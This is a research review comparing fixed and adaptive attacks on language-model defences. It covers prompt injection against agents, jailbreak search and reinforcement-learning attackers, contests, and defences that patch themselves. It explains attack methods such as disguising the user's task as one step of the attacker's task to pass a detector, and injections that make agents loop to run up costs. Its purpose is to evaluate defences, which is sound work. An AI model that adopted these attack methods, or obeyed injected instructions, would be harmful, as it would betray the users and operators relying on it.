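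The gradient attack calculates which token changes would make the attacker's desired reply more likely. It needs access to the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable for text. They used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training receives the part of the research paper that explains the defence. Over five rounds, it writes an attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the attack. It trains on 32 such sessions for each task. The score includes the probability the target assigned to the text that the attacker wanted, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot see. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ.

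The same method defeated Data Sentinel, which asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the defence flags the text as containing an injection. The attacker had to pass this check and still make the main model do a different task from the one it was given. Its first attempts were simple and scored badly, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. The final attack presented the user's task as one step within the attacker's task, so the text passed the check. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

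The search attack keeps a pool of earlier injections. At each step, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of them with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10 to show whether a failed attempt came close. When the defence is a filter, the attacker also receives the filter's verdict and confidence score. An unsuccessful search stops after 800 queries to the target.

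For the fourth method, Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

### One template against a search

For prompt injections against agents, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack and the search on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The fixed attack was a single template that comes with the benchmark. Each cell below gives the template's success rate, then the search's.

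| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
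| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95% when attackers adapt. The 1% comes from a model already trained against injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting did little even against the fixed template, which worked 30% of the time without a defence and 28% of the time with Spotlighting.

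MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist injections, so the top row shows the effect of that training. The template's success rate fell from 35% to 5%, while the search's fell only from 100% to 96%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% for fixed attacks on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues argue that low figures like these are misleading because developers often use known attacks to design or train a defence, and public collections of attacks are small. A fixed test may then contain attacks much like those the defence has already learned to block.

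The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the fixed test could not show whether any of the defences helped. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. This drop is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that more parallel searches would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate.

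PIGuard held up best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The MELON figure for Llama comes from the search that had full details of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because an injection then can't redirect the agent in most of these scenarios. These defences work only for a limited range of tasks. Because they were left out, the results don't show that every kind of defence fails.

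### The contest participants

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the contest participants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in each scenario at least one participant succeeded. The participants did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked.

The 100% combines the efforts of many people, up to several hundred per scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Nasr and colleagues think the search would also have done much better with several independent runs, because its results varied greatly between runs.

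A defence can fail in the contest even if it stops nearly every submission. MELON cut the success rate of submissions against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but some participants still succeeded.

For some other defences, a larger share of submissions succeeded when the defence was present. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. It seems unlikely that Spotlighting helped the attackers this much. Participants chose which challenges to attempt, and many kept submitting after they had succeeded because there was a prize for the shortest successful attack. The submissions with and without Spotlighting may therefore come from participants with different levels of skill and practice.

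### How much protection is left?

Later studies found similar gaps with other defences. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of filters that reduced the success rate of earlier attacks to 0% on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. Their own staged attack then succeeded 71% of the time against this pipeline.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean that the attacker has bypassed the defence, because an attacker with ten tries will also break an undefended model more often than an attacker with one. Bayoumi and colleagues tested both defended and undefended models, so their results can show how much protection remains.

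The tests covered three defences against jailbreaks. The self-reminder adds a note telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the whole user message as data that the model should not obey. The layered defence combines the two, then has the model reread its own reply in a separate context and withhold it if it looks harmful.

The last two columns of the table below compare each defence with the undefended model under the same kind of test. For example, with fixed prompts, the layered defence on Qwen cut attack success from 34.0% to 9.7%, a reduction of (34.0 − 9.7)/34.0, or 71%.

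| Model | Defence | ASR, one fixed prompt | ASR, ten adaptive attempts | Reduction, fixed | Reduction, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | | |
| | Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 31% | 19% |
| | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 40% | 24% |
| | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | | |
| | Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 63% | 66% |
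| | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 68% | 34% |
| | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 82% | 75% |

On Qwen, every defence loses much of its effect when attackers adapt. On Llama, adaptation doubles the attack success rate against the self-reminder, but it also more than doubles the rate against the undefended model, so the self-reminder cuts attack success by about two thirds against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Spotlighting loses half its effect.

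With the fixed prompts, the attack success rate on Llama was 8.0% against the self-reminder and 7.0% against Spotlighting, too close to tell apart with 300 requests. Under adaptive attack, Spotlighting was nearly twice as easy to beat, so someone choosing between them on the fixed results alone might well have picked the weaker one.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks against each defence on the model Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the strongest fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40, because running adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much. He and colleagues chose those 40 from cases where a fixed attack had already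 worked on the undefended model, so some of the rise may come from easier cases.

Comparing defended and undefended models on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. The strongest adaptive attack, a search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in 57.5% of cases with no defence, 50.0% with PIGuard, 30.0% with MELON and 25.0% with MetaSecAlign. PIGuard thus gave little protection against this attack, although no fixed attack had beaten it more than 6% of the time. MetaSecAlign cut the success rate by more than half.

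Nasr and colleagues had broken MetaSecAlign 96% of the time with a similar search, but they used a much larger model, different scenarios, and 800 queries per scenario instead of 200. An adaptive success rate depends on the attacker and target as much as on the defence.

Some adaptive attacks are also weak, so surviving them is not a hard test of a defence. Of the six that He and colleagues ran, three did no better on the undefended model than the weakest of five types of fixed attack, even though they were tested on more vulnerable cases.

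He and colleagues also trained their own defence, RETA, which makes the model write out, before each action, whether that action follows from the user's request. The strongest of the six attacks beat it in 3 of 40 cases on Qwen3-4B (7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 20%). RETA may be a real improvement, but its designers also ran the attacks, and other attackers have often broken defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests.

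### Models with only their built-in safeguards

Adaptive attacks can also test models that have no defence beyond their training to refuse harmful requests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks used six kinds of template, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in role-play. In the main adaptive attack, a tree search, another model wrote several versions of a prompt, dropped the ones that did badly and developed the rest. Franco also tried rewriting each request once to make it persuasive, without feedback from the target.

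| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row uses a different unit from the others. Franco counted each templated prompt as an attempt, so one request with six templates gave six attempts. A tree search counted as one attempt per request, however many prompts it tried. On Opus 4.8, the templates succeeded 80 times, so they succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. The tree search succeeded on 667. Its success rate per request was therefore at least eight times as high, whereas the percentages in the table differ by a factor of fifty.

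The persuasive rewrites are also fixed attacks, and on Fable 5.1 they did almost as well as the tree search. A near-zero result for well-known templates is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle other fixed attacks. The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less reliable, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1.

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used software that normally improves prompts for everyday tasks to make a model's replies to harmful questions as dangerous as possible. The software rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. A judge model rated each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous).

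| Model | Mean danger score at the start | Highest mean score after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 |

These figures are the judge's mean scores, not success rates, so 0.35 could come from a third of the replies being fully dangerous or from all of them being somewhat dangerous. The same judge guided the optimisation, so some of the rise may reflect wording that it happened to rate highly. Finally, chatbot users can't normally change the system prompt, although developers who build products on a model can.

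### Would a real attacker have these resources?

Few real attackers have the specially trained model, hundreds of queries and description of the defence used in these tests, but Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers usually assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues count a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can muster, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

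Many of the attacks also needed few queries or little computing power. The search needed a median of 14 queries to beat Spotlighting on Gemini and 110 to beat MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the highest median for any combination of defence and model. These medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacks on a single consumer graphics card, taking about four minutes per request.

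The objection is stronger when it concerns access. The reinforcement learning attack used the target's probabilities, the search received the filters' confidence scores, and the contest participants watched the agent work. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant may see none of this. More computing power would not supply the missing information, so Nasr and colleagues' reply does not fully answer this part. They do accept that filters can be useful in practice against unsophisticated attacks.

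### Three changes at once

An adaptive attacker may know about the defence, make more attempts and react to the results. Most of these studies change at least two of those factors at once between the fixed and adaptive tests, so the difference in rates doesn't show which change mattered.

The results for MELON on Llama partly separate the effect of knowing the defence from the effects of searching. The template succeeded 23% of the time, the search without details of MELON 76%, and the search with those details 95%. Knowing the details therefore added 19 points. The 53-point gap between the template and the search without details combines the effects of having up to 800 tries, learning from each one, and starting from a different attack.

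The contest participants and the attacker used by Bayoumi and colleagues had no description of the defence, but they too had extra tries and feedback. The testers hired by Li and colleagues also had longer conversations. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the reinforcement learning attacker had read about the defence, made many attempts and learned from the results.

A tester could measure the effect of feedback alone by comparing the search with 800 injections that the same model writes without seeing any results. Bayoumi and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind by hiding the target's replies from their attacker.

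## How much comes from reacting, and how much from extra tries?

Adaptive attackers usually get extra tries as well as feedback, so a tester needs to know what the tries would have achieved alone.

### What repetition does by itself

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

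1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An injected email that works 2% of the time has a 26% chance of working at least once in 15 tries, and an 87% chance in 100. The chance rises with more tries even if the attacker sends the same email every time, because the model's replies vary.

For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the AgentDojo benchmark to test agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five injected tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. With one attempt each, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, without adapting it between attempts, the average rose to 80%.

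With p = 57%, the formula gives success in practically every case after 25 tries, but the rate in CAISI's test was only 80%. The formula treats every case as equally vulnerable, and real cases differ. If attacks always succeeded in half of the cases and never in the rest, the success rate would be 50% after one try and still 50% after a thousand. About a fifth of CAISI's cases withstood all 25 tries. A case with a 10% chance of success per try would withstand that many only 7% of the time, so the chance was probably well below 10% in many of these cases.

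The effect of repetition varies widely from one test to another. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Jailbreak-R1, a model that writes single jailbreak prompts without seeing any replies. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one prompt per request succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench requests, and at least one of 50 prompts succeeded on 93.5%. *CoER* (Zhang and colleagues) tested a defended agent against injections from trained attackers. The success rate also started at about 15%, but it rose to only 23% after eight separate attempts per case, compared with the 73% the formula predicts.

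Since these two tests began at almost the same rate, a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what repetition will add.

### What a success curve can show

Jain and colleagues built a benchmark with 21 scenarios. In each one, the target has a job to do, the attacker controls part of what it reads, and a program checks the output. In one, the target is a senior reviewer who has to reject conference papers with low scores, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviews. In another, the target is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to extract the password.

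Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. Each of the nine pairings played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 runs. Each run allowed up to 15 attempts and stopped at the first success. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by a given attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Target: Opus 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro | All runs |
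|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% (3 of 945) |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% (35) |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% (48) |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% (85) |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% (108) |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found almost nothing. But the rise from 0.3% to 11.4% does not prove that the attackers learned from the replies. With only three early successes, the true first-attempt rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and at that rate at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 13% of the time.

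The change in success rate from one attempt to the next is more informative than the overall rate. If attempts are independent and equally good, the success rate per attempt stays level, or falls as the easy cases drop out. Here it rose from 0.3% on the first attempt to about 1.7% on the second and third, then fell below 1% for the rest. The second and third attempts may have been better than the first because the attacker could react to the replies, but an attacker that expects more rounds may also use its first message to probe.

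The benefit of extra rounds also depended on the attacker. Under identical rules, Opus succeeded in 17% of its runs as attacker, Gemini in 12% and GPT-5.4 in 5%.

The MT-JailBench study by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *CoER*) reduced the number of tries rather than increasing it. It compared five published methods for jailbreaking a model over a conversation, using 159 HarmBench requests. Under the ample budget, each method ran in its original configuration, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The tight budget allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

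Each method also came with its own judge, and some judges were lenient. The study therefore counted the results again, accepting a success only if three judges agreed. These are the figures for GPT-5.

| Method | How it writes its messages | Own judge: ample → tight | Three judges: ample → tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack (CoA) | Plans ahead, then rewords | 81.1% → 45.9% | 20.8% → 11.3% |
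| Foot-in-the-Door | Plans ahead, then rewords | 71.1% → 65.4% | 12.0% → 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | Writes each one after reading the replies | 56.6% → 31.8% | 37.7% → 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | Plans ahead, then rewords | 35.2% → 15.1% | 25.8% → 10.7% |
| Crescendo | Writes each one after reading the replies | 24.1% → 24.8% | 19.0% → 18.3% |

CoA's success rate fell 35 percentage points when its budget shrank, while Crescendo's did not fall. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that for methods like CoA, the success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker could do. That searching includes reacting, because these methods retry or restart in response to a refusal or a low-scoring reply. A smaller budget therefore removes chances to react as well as tries.

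With a tight budget and three judges, the two methods that write each message after reading the replies did best on all four models compared, including GPT-5. This suggests that reacting matters more when tries are scarce, but the methods also differ in other ways, including the quality of their instructions to the attacking model.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the methods. Replacing the part of Crescendo that writes messages with its counterpart from another method generally lowered success the most, while changing the rules for rewording or retrying had smaller effects. With budgets controlled, combining Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models, and beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several. Better use of feedback can therefore raise success without a larger budget, although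 every version compared reacts in some way.

### The same number of tries, with and without memory

Jain and colleagues ran a control experiment that gave two attackers 15 attempts each. One had a record of its earlier messages, the target's replies and the scoring program's feedback. The other started every attempt without a record. The attacker with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and the attacker without one succeeded in none of 36. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

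The attacker without a history failed in all of its roughly 540 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was probably below 0.55%. Even at 0.55%, the attacker would need about 80 attempts to match a success rate of 13 in 36. By this rough estimate, having a history helped at least as much as having five times as many attempts.

This result comes from only three relatively easy scenarios. In the main experiment, attackers succeeded in 26% of runs on these three, compared with 11% overall. Each arm had only three runs for each combination of scenario, attacker and target. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 2 of its 18 runs with the same kind of history. In two of the successes, the target approved code that the attacker had repaired, which is arguably not a security failure. Excluding those two still leaves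 11 successes against 0.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker without a history could see neither the target's replies nor its own earlier messages, so it may have written much the same message fifteen times. An attacker that could see only its own messages could vary them and would still be a fixed adversary. Jain and colleagues did not test such an attacker. Their control shows that memory helps, but some of the benefit may come from avoiding repetition rather than from reacting to the target.

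Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, looked more closely at what an attacker needs to remember. Their attack runs over a conversation in which a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for risk. If a turn does not beat the best score so far, the program normally deletes it from the conversation and tries again, up to a set limit. It can do this because API users supply the conversation history themselves. The target no longer sees its own refusal, while the attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed.

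Four versions of the attack had the same limit of 20 queries per run. ASR@5 here counts five whole runs, not five attempts.

| Version | ASR@5 |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 51.1% |
| No summary, but the attacker gets the reason for each rejection | 48.3% |
| The attacker forgets rejected turns | 36.1% |
| Rejected turns stay in the conversation | 35.6% |

The attacker did 15 points worse without the rejected turns in its memory, and giving it the reasons for the rejections recovered 12 of those points. Most of the gain therefore came from remembering failures, and little from the summary. Novikova and colleagues argue that repeated sampling alone can't easily explain such a gap between versions with equal budgets. The argument is sound, but the attacker without the rejected turns had again lost both its own messages and the reasons they failed.

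The figures average two tests, one on Llama 3 8B and one on GPT-4o. All the models targeted in the study are old. The Llama success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so that test seems to have used only 15 tasks. If so, a single task would move the average by 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between the top two rows.

Novikova and colleagues also report that a single run of their attack often beats five runs of earlier methods. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions of the same attack. In one run against GPT-4o, their implementation of Crescendo succeeded on 4.4% of HarmBench tasks, even with the larger of their two attacker models. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of HarmBench requests against the same model, with a tight budget and three judges. The studies used different attacker models, judges and selections of tasks, and these choices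 can matter far more than whether an attack reacts.

Their data also show that reacting to the score can waste tries. A score above 20 meant that the target had begun to engage with the task, but higher scores did not reliably mean that success was closer. Once a run had scored 80 to 100 without succeeding, almost no later turn could beat that score, so the program kept rejecting turns until it ran out of retries. Only 8.7% of these runs went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of runs whose best score was between 40 and 60.

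### Feedback from the wrong task

In *CoER*, Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the effects by removing different kinds of information one at a time. Their trained attacker could place up to three injections in the material an agent read during a single task. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B with no added defence. Each version of the attacker faced the same 1,187 cases.

| What the attacker could see | Successes | ASR |
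|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.8% |
| No updates on what the agent did | 437 | 36.8% |
| History from a different task | 427 | 36.0% |
| None of its own earlier injections | 425 | 35.8% |
| No history and no record of the agent's actions | 351 | 29.6% |

Removing all the feedback led to a drop of 9.2 points, but replacing the history with one from another task led to a drop of only 2.8. About 70% of the benefit therefore remained, even though the replacement history contained nothing about how this agent responded to the last injection.

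A failure message can still help the attacker even if most of it is irrelevant. The standard message included an instruction to try a completely different approach, which encourages variety. The attacker had also trained with histories, so it may have performed worse without one.

The 9.2 points probably overstate the value of reacting for another reason. The version without feedback also lost the record of the user's task and the agent's work so far. The attacker needs that record even for its first injection, which it is instructed to disguise as part of the agent's current task. Some of the loss may therefore come from a worse first attempt.

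The smaller differences could be noise. Zhang and colleagues ran the full version twice with identical settings and got 460 and 466 successes. If the arms are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference between two arms is about four points, which is larger than either the 2.8-point loss from the wrong history or the 1.9-point loss from withholding the agent's latest actions. Using the same cases in each arm should reduce the error, but the experiment still covers only one attacker, one target and one random seed.

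A separate test varied the number of injections. With full feedback, the attacker succeeded in 28.6% of cases with one injection, 37.2% with two and 39.3% with three. Without feedback, three injections succeeded in 29.6% of cases, barely more than one injection with feedback. The single injection was made with access to the task record and the three were not, so this comparison doesn't show whether extra tries help without feedback. Testing one injection without the record would show how much the missing context lowered the success rate.

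Together, these experiments give good evidence that an attacker does better when it remembers its failures. The evidence that it needs the target's actual replies is much weaker. *CoER* measured something close to this and found an effect of two or three points.

### Preparation can replace reaction

Feng and colleagues trained an attacker that writes all its messages for a conversation in advance, which makes it a fixed adversary. It still had the highest success rate in their main comparison.

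Their interactive competitors were at a disadvantage in much of that comparison. Most of them generated their messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, and Feng and colleagues then tested the finished messages on other models too, so only the GPT-4.1-mini results show these methods reacting to the model under test. On HarmBench, the success rates against GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt per request were as follows:

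| Attack | Reads replies during the attack? | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA | No | 79.8% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, which splits the request into pieces by a fixed method | No | 62.3% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 47.8% |
| X-Teaming | Yes, but from GPT-4o | 44.7% |
| GOAT, which combines known jailbreak techniques | Yes | 29.6% |

SEMA's attacker had learned from replies before the test, through the same kind of reinforcement learning that Yin and colleagues used. During training, a program tried its plans on Llama 3.1 8B. Another model scored each final reply using the formula

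½ × alignment × (risk + detail),

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original harmful request. Because it multiplies the rest, a dangerous and detailed answer to some other question earns nothing.

So the comparison is between a trained attacker that doesn't react and mostly untrained attackers that do. It shows that training can help more than reacting, but not that reacting is useless. SEMA's lead was also much smaller on GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant model in the study. On HarmBench, one judge gave SEMA 39.0% and Crescendo 35.2%, and another gave both 15.1%. Crescendo came this close even though it had probably been reacting to GPT-4.1-mini.

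Feng and colleagues also give a reason reacting can hurt. When a target deflects a harmful request, an attacker that builds on the reply may follow it into a harmless topic. With one interactive method, the attacker started from a request for a guide to identity theft and ended by asking how a famous con man had influenced modern security practice. The target answered, but the attacker was no longer pursuing the original request. Novikova and colleagues found a similar problem in some of their failed runs, where the attacker recorded the safer topic in its summary as the promising direction. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful replies, but language models used as attackers don't always do so.

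People can do the preparation too. In the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and testing the attacks on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments. This gain did not require the attack to react to anything during the final test.

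Some attackers have to prepare everything before the attack starts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, studied injections that keep an agent working by making it treat its task as unfinished, which runs up the owner's computing bill. They assume the attacker can't watch the agent or change the injected text once the agent has started. Ten fixed strategies, tested on eight agents, made the agents take 2.33 times as many steps on average.

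LoopTrap, an automated attacker, first runs the target agent eight times on simple questions, four with an injection and four without. It uses the results to estimate which kinds of manipulation the agent is vulnerable to. It then chooses a strategy, writes several versions for the task, and uses the one it rates highest. It revises its approach after failures and saves successful patterns for later targets. These attacks made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average.

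Much of this improvement could come from choosing the right fixed strategy for each agent. For example, telling an agent it had covered only part of the work made GPT-4o take 4.57 times as many steps, but Kimi-K2-Thinking only 1.11 times as many. Picking the best of the ten strategies for each agent gives an average of 3.14, about two thirds of the way from 2.33 to 3.57. This figure is somewhat too high because the strategies were picked after seeing the results, and the comparison is fair only if the tasks were similar. Still, it suggests that using a few trial runs to choose a strategy may achieve much of what the full system does.

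### When tries are enough

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker that doesn't react needs

k = ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − p)

attempts to reach an overall success rate of S. To match a reactive attacker that succeeds half the time, it needs about 35 attempts if each has a 2% chance, and about 6,900 if each has a 0.01% chance. Thirty-five emails are cheap to send, while thousands might attract attention or exceed a limit on the account.

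In a public contest that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, or roughly 600 attempts each. An attacker who makes 600 independent tries has an even chance of succeeding at least once if each try has a 0.12% chance of working. The participants could learn as they went, so their results don't measure the effect of repetition alone.

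Extra tries need some variety, but ordinary randomness may supply enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this in MT-JailBench by running whole attacks repeatedly. Crescendo's message writer used the same general strategy every time and relied on random sampling to produce different conversations, while X-Teaming's writer followed a deliberately different strategy in each run. Crescendo's success rate rose faster, but the two eventually reached similar levels. Planned variety may therefore be unnecessary, but the test doesn't show whether reacting is, because both attackers read replies within each run.

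Using several attacker models is another way to add variety. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone. But they also used three times as many runs, so giving the extra runs to the best attacker might have worked just as well.

Repetition is enough when a prepared attack already works now and then, attempts are easy to make, and the target does not become more careful after seeing earlier ones. It helps little in cases where the attack almost never succeeds, such as the one-fifth of cases that withstood 25 attempts in CAISI's test. In those cases the attacker needs a different approach, which it can prepare in advance or find by learning from failures. Reacting is most valuable when attempts without it nearly always fail, tries are limited, and failures reveal something useful. The control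 experiment with 13 successes against none is the clearest example, although it does not show how much the attacker learned from the replies themselves.

Someone attempting a jailbreak can adjust to every reply, but a stranger who plants instructions in an email may get no feedback. The stranger may only be able to improve their odds by preparing better or sending more emails.

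## What happens when the defence also remembers or learns?

Most adaptive tests let the attacker learn from each failure while the target stays the same. Deployed systems, however, often change too. An assistant may still have the attacker's last ten messages in its context. Its operator may add a rule after an incident, or its developer may have trained it against an attacker that was also improving. The attacker's success rate then depends on the history of both the attacker and the target.

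### A target that remembers

In their main benchmark, Jain and colleagues gave the target a fresh session for every attempt. In a separate experiment, they varied whether the target could see the earlier exchanges and whether the attacker's instructions were written for a new session each time or for one continuing conversation. The instructions were therefore wrong about the target in two of the four arms. The attacker was always Claude Opus, and each arm had 54 runs, spread evenly over three scenarios and three target models.

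| Attacker's instructions assume | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 31 of 54 (57%) | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| One continuing conversation | 2 of 54 (4%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

With the separate-session instructions, the attacker succeeded 31 times against the target without memory and 17 times against the target with it. A gap this large would arise by chance in roughly one in 90 experiments. Nearly all of the gap came from one scenario, in which the target lists the action items from a meeting and the attacker controls part of the transcript. Memory reduced successes there from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18, but only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36 in the other two scenarios combined. Perhaps a target that has already read several versions of the same transcript is less likely to rely on the next one, but the experiment doesn't show why the scenarios differ.

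With the other instructions, the target's memory seemed to help the attacker, which succeeded 8 times instead of 2. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. A real effect is also plausible, because an attacker acting as if the conversation will continue may use its first messages to set up later ones, and this preparation is lost if the target doesn't retain those messages.

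Against a target that remembers, the attacker succeeded 17 times (31%) with instructions that were wrong for the situation and 8 times (15%) with instructions that fit it. A real attacker can use whichever approach works, so 31% is a better guide to the risk, even though the arm with matching instructions looks like the fairest test. The fall from 31 successes to 8 can't be attributed entirely to the target's memory, because the instructions changed too. Against a target that starts afresh, changing the instructions alone cut successes from 31 to 2.

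A fresh-session test probably overstates the risk for a system that keeps failed attempts in view and gives the attacker no way to clear them, such as a long support thread. Novikova and colleagues found that their attack did worse when rejected turns stayed in the conversation. The same test can understate the risk where an attacker can build on the target's replies, because an attacker can't lead a target step by step from harmless questions to a forbidden one if the target forgets each step. Most of the successful human attacks that Li and colleagues recorded took more than one turn.

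Many chat services let users continue a conversation or start a new one. An attacker can choose whichever works better each time, so a test that allows only one option may miss attacks that the other makes possible.

### Patches and rules learned from failures

A target can also change between runs. The simplest change is a patch, such as a new paragraph in its instructions. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that told the target to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. They ran a live attacker against both versions in six scenarios. The patch cut the attacker's successes from 110 of 270 runs to 70.

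The patch's effect was very uneven. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in the scenario where the attacker tries to get a weak conference paper accepted, and from 10 of 45 to none in a game shop where the attacker poses as the game master. All 23 earlier successes in these two scenarios were against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the scenario with a previous user's password, the attacker succeeded 18 times both before and after the patch. The attacker could react to the patched target's replies, but its general method stayed the same, so the zeros do not rule out an attack designed around the new paragraph.

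Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, automated this kind of patching without changing the agent's weights. After the agent finishes a task, a judge model reads the full record. If the judge finds harm, another step turns the failure into a general rule that states which warning signs to check for and how to respond. The system stores the rules in a tree, with broad rules above specific ones. Before the next task, it looks up the three rules that seem most relevant, along with the broader rules above them, and adds them all to the agent's instructions. The memory starts empty for each benchmark, so it offers no protection until an attack has succeeded and the judge has detected it.

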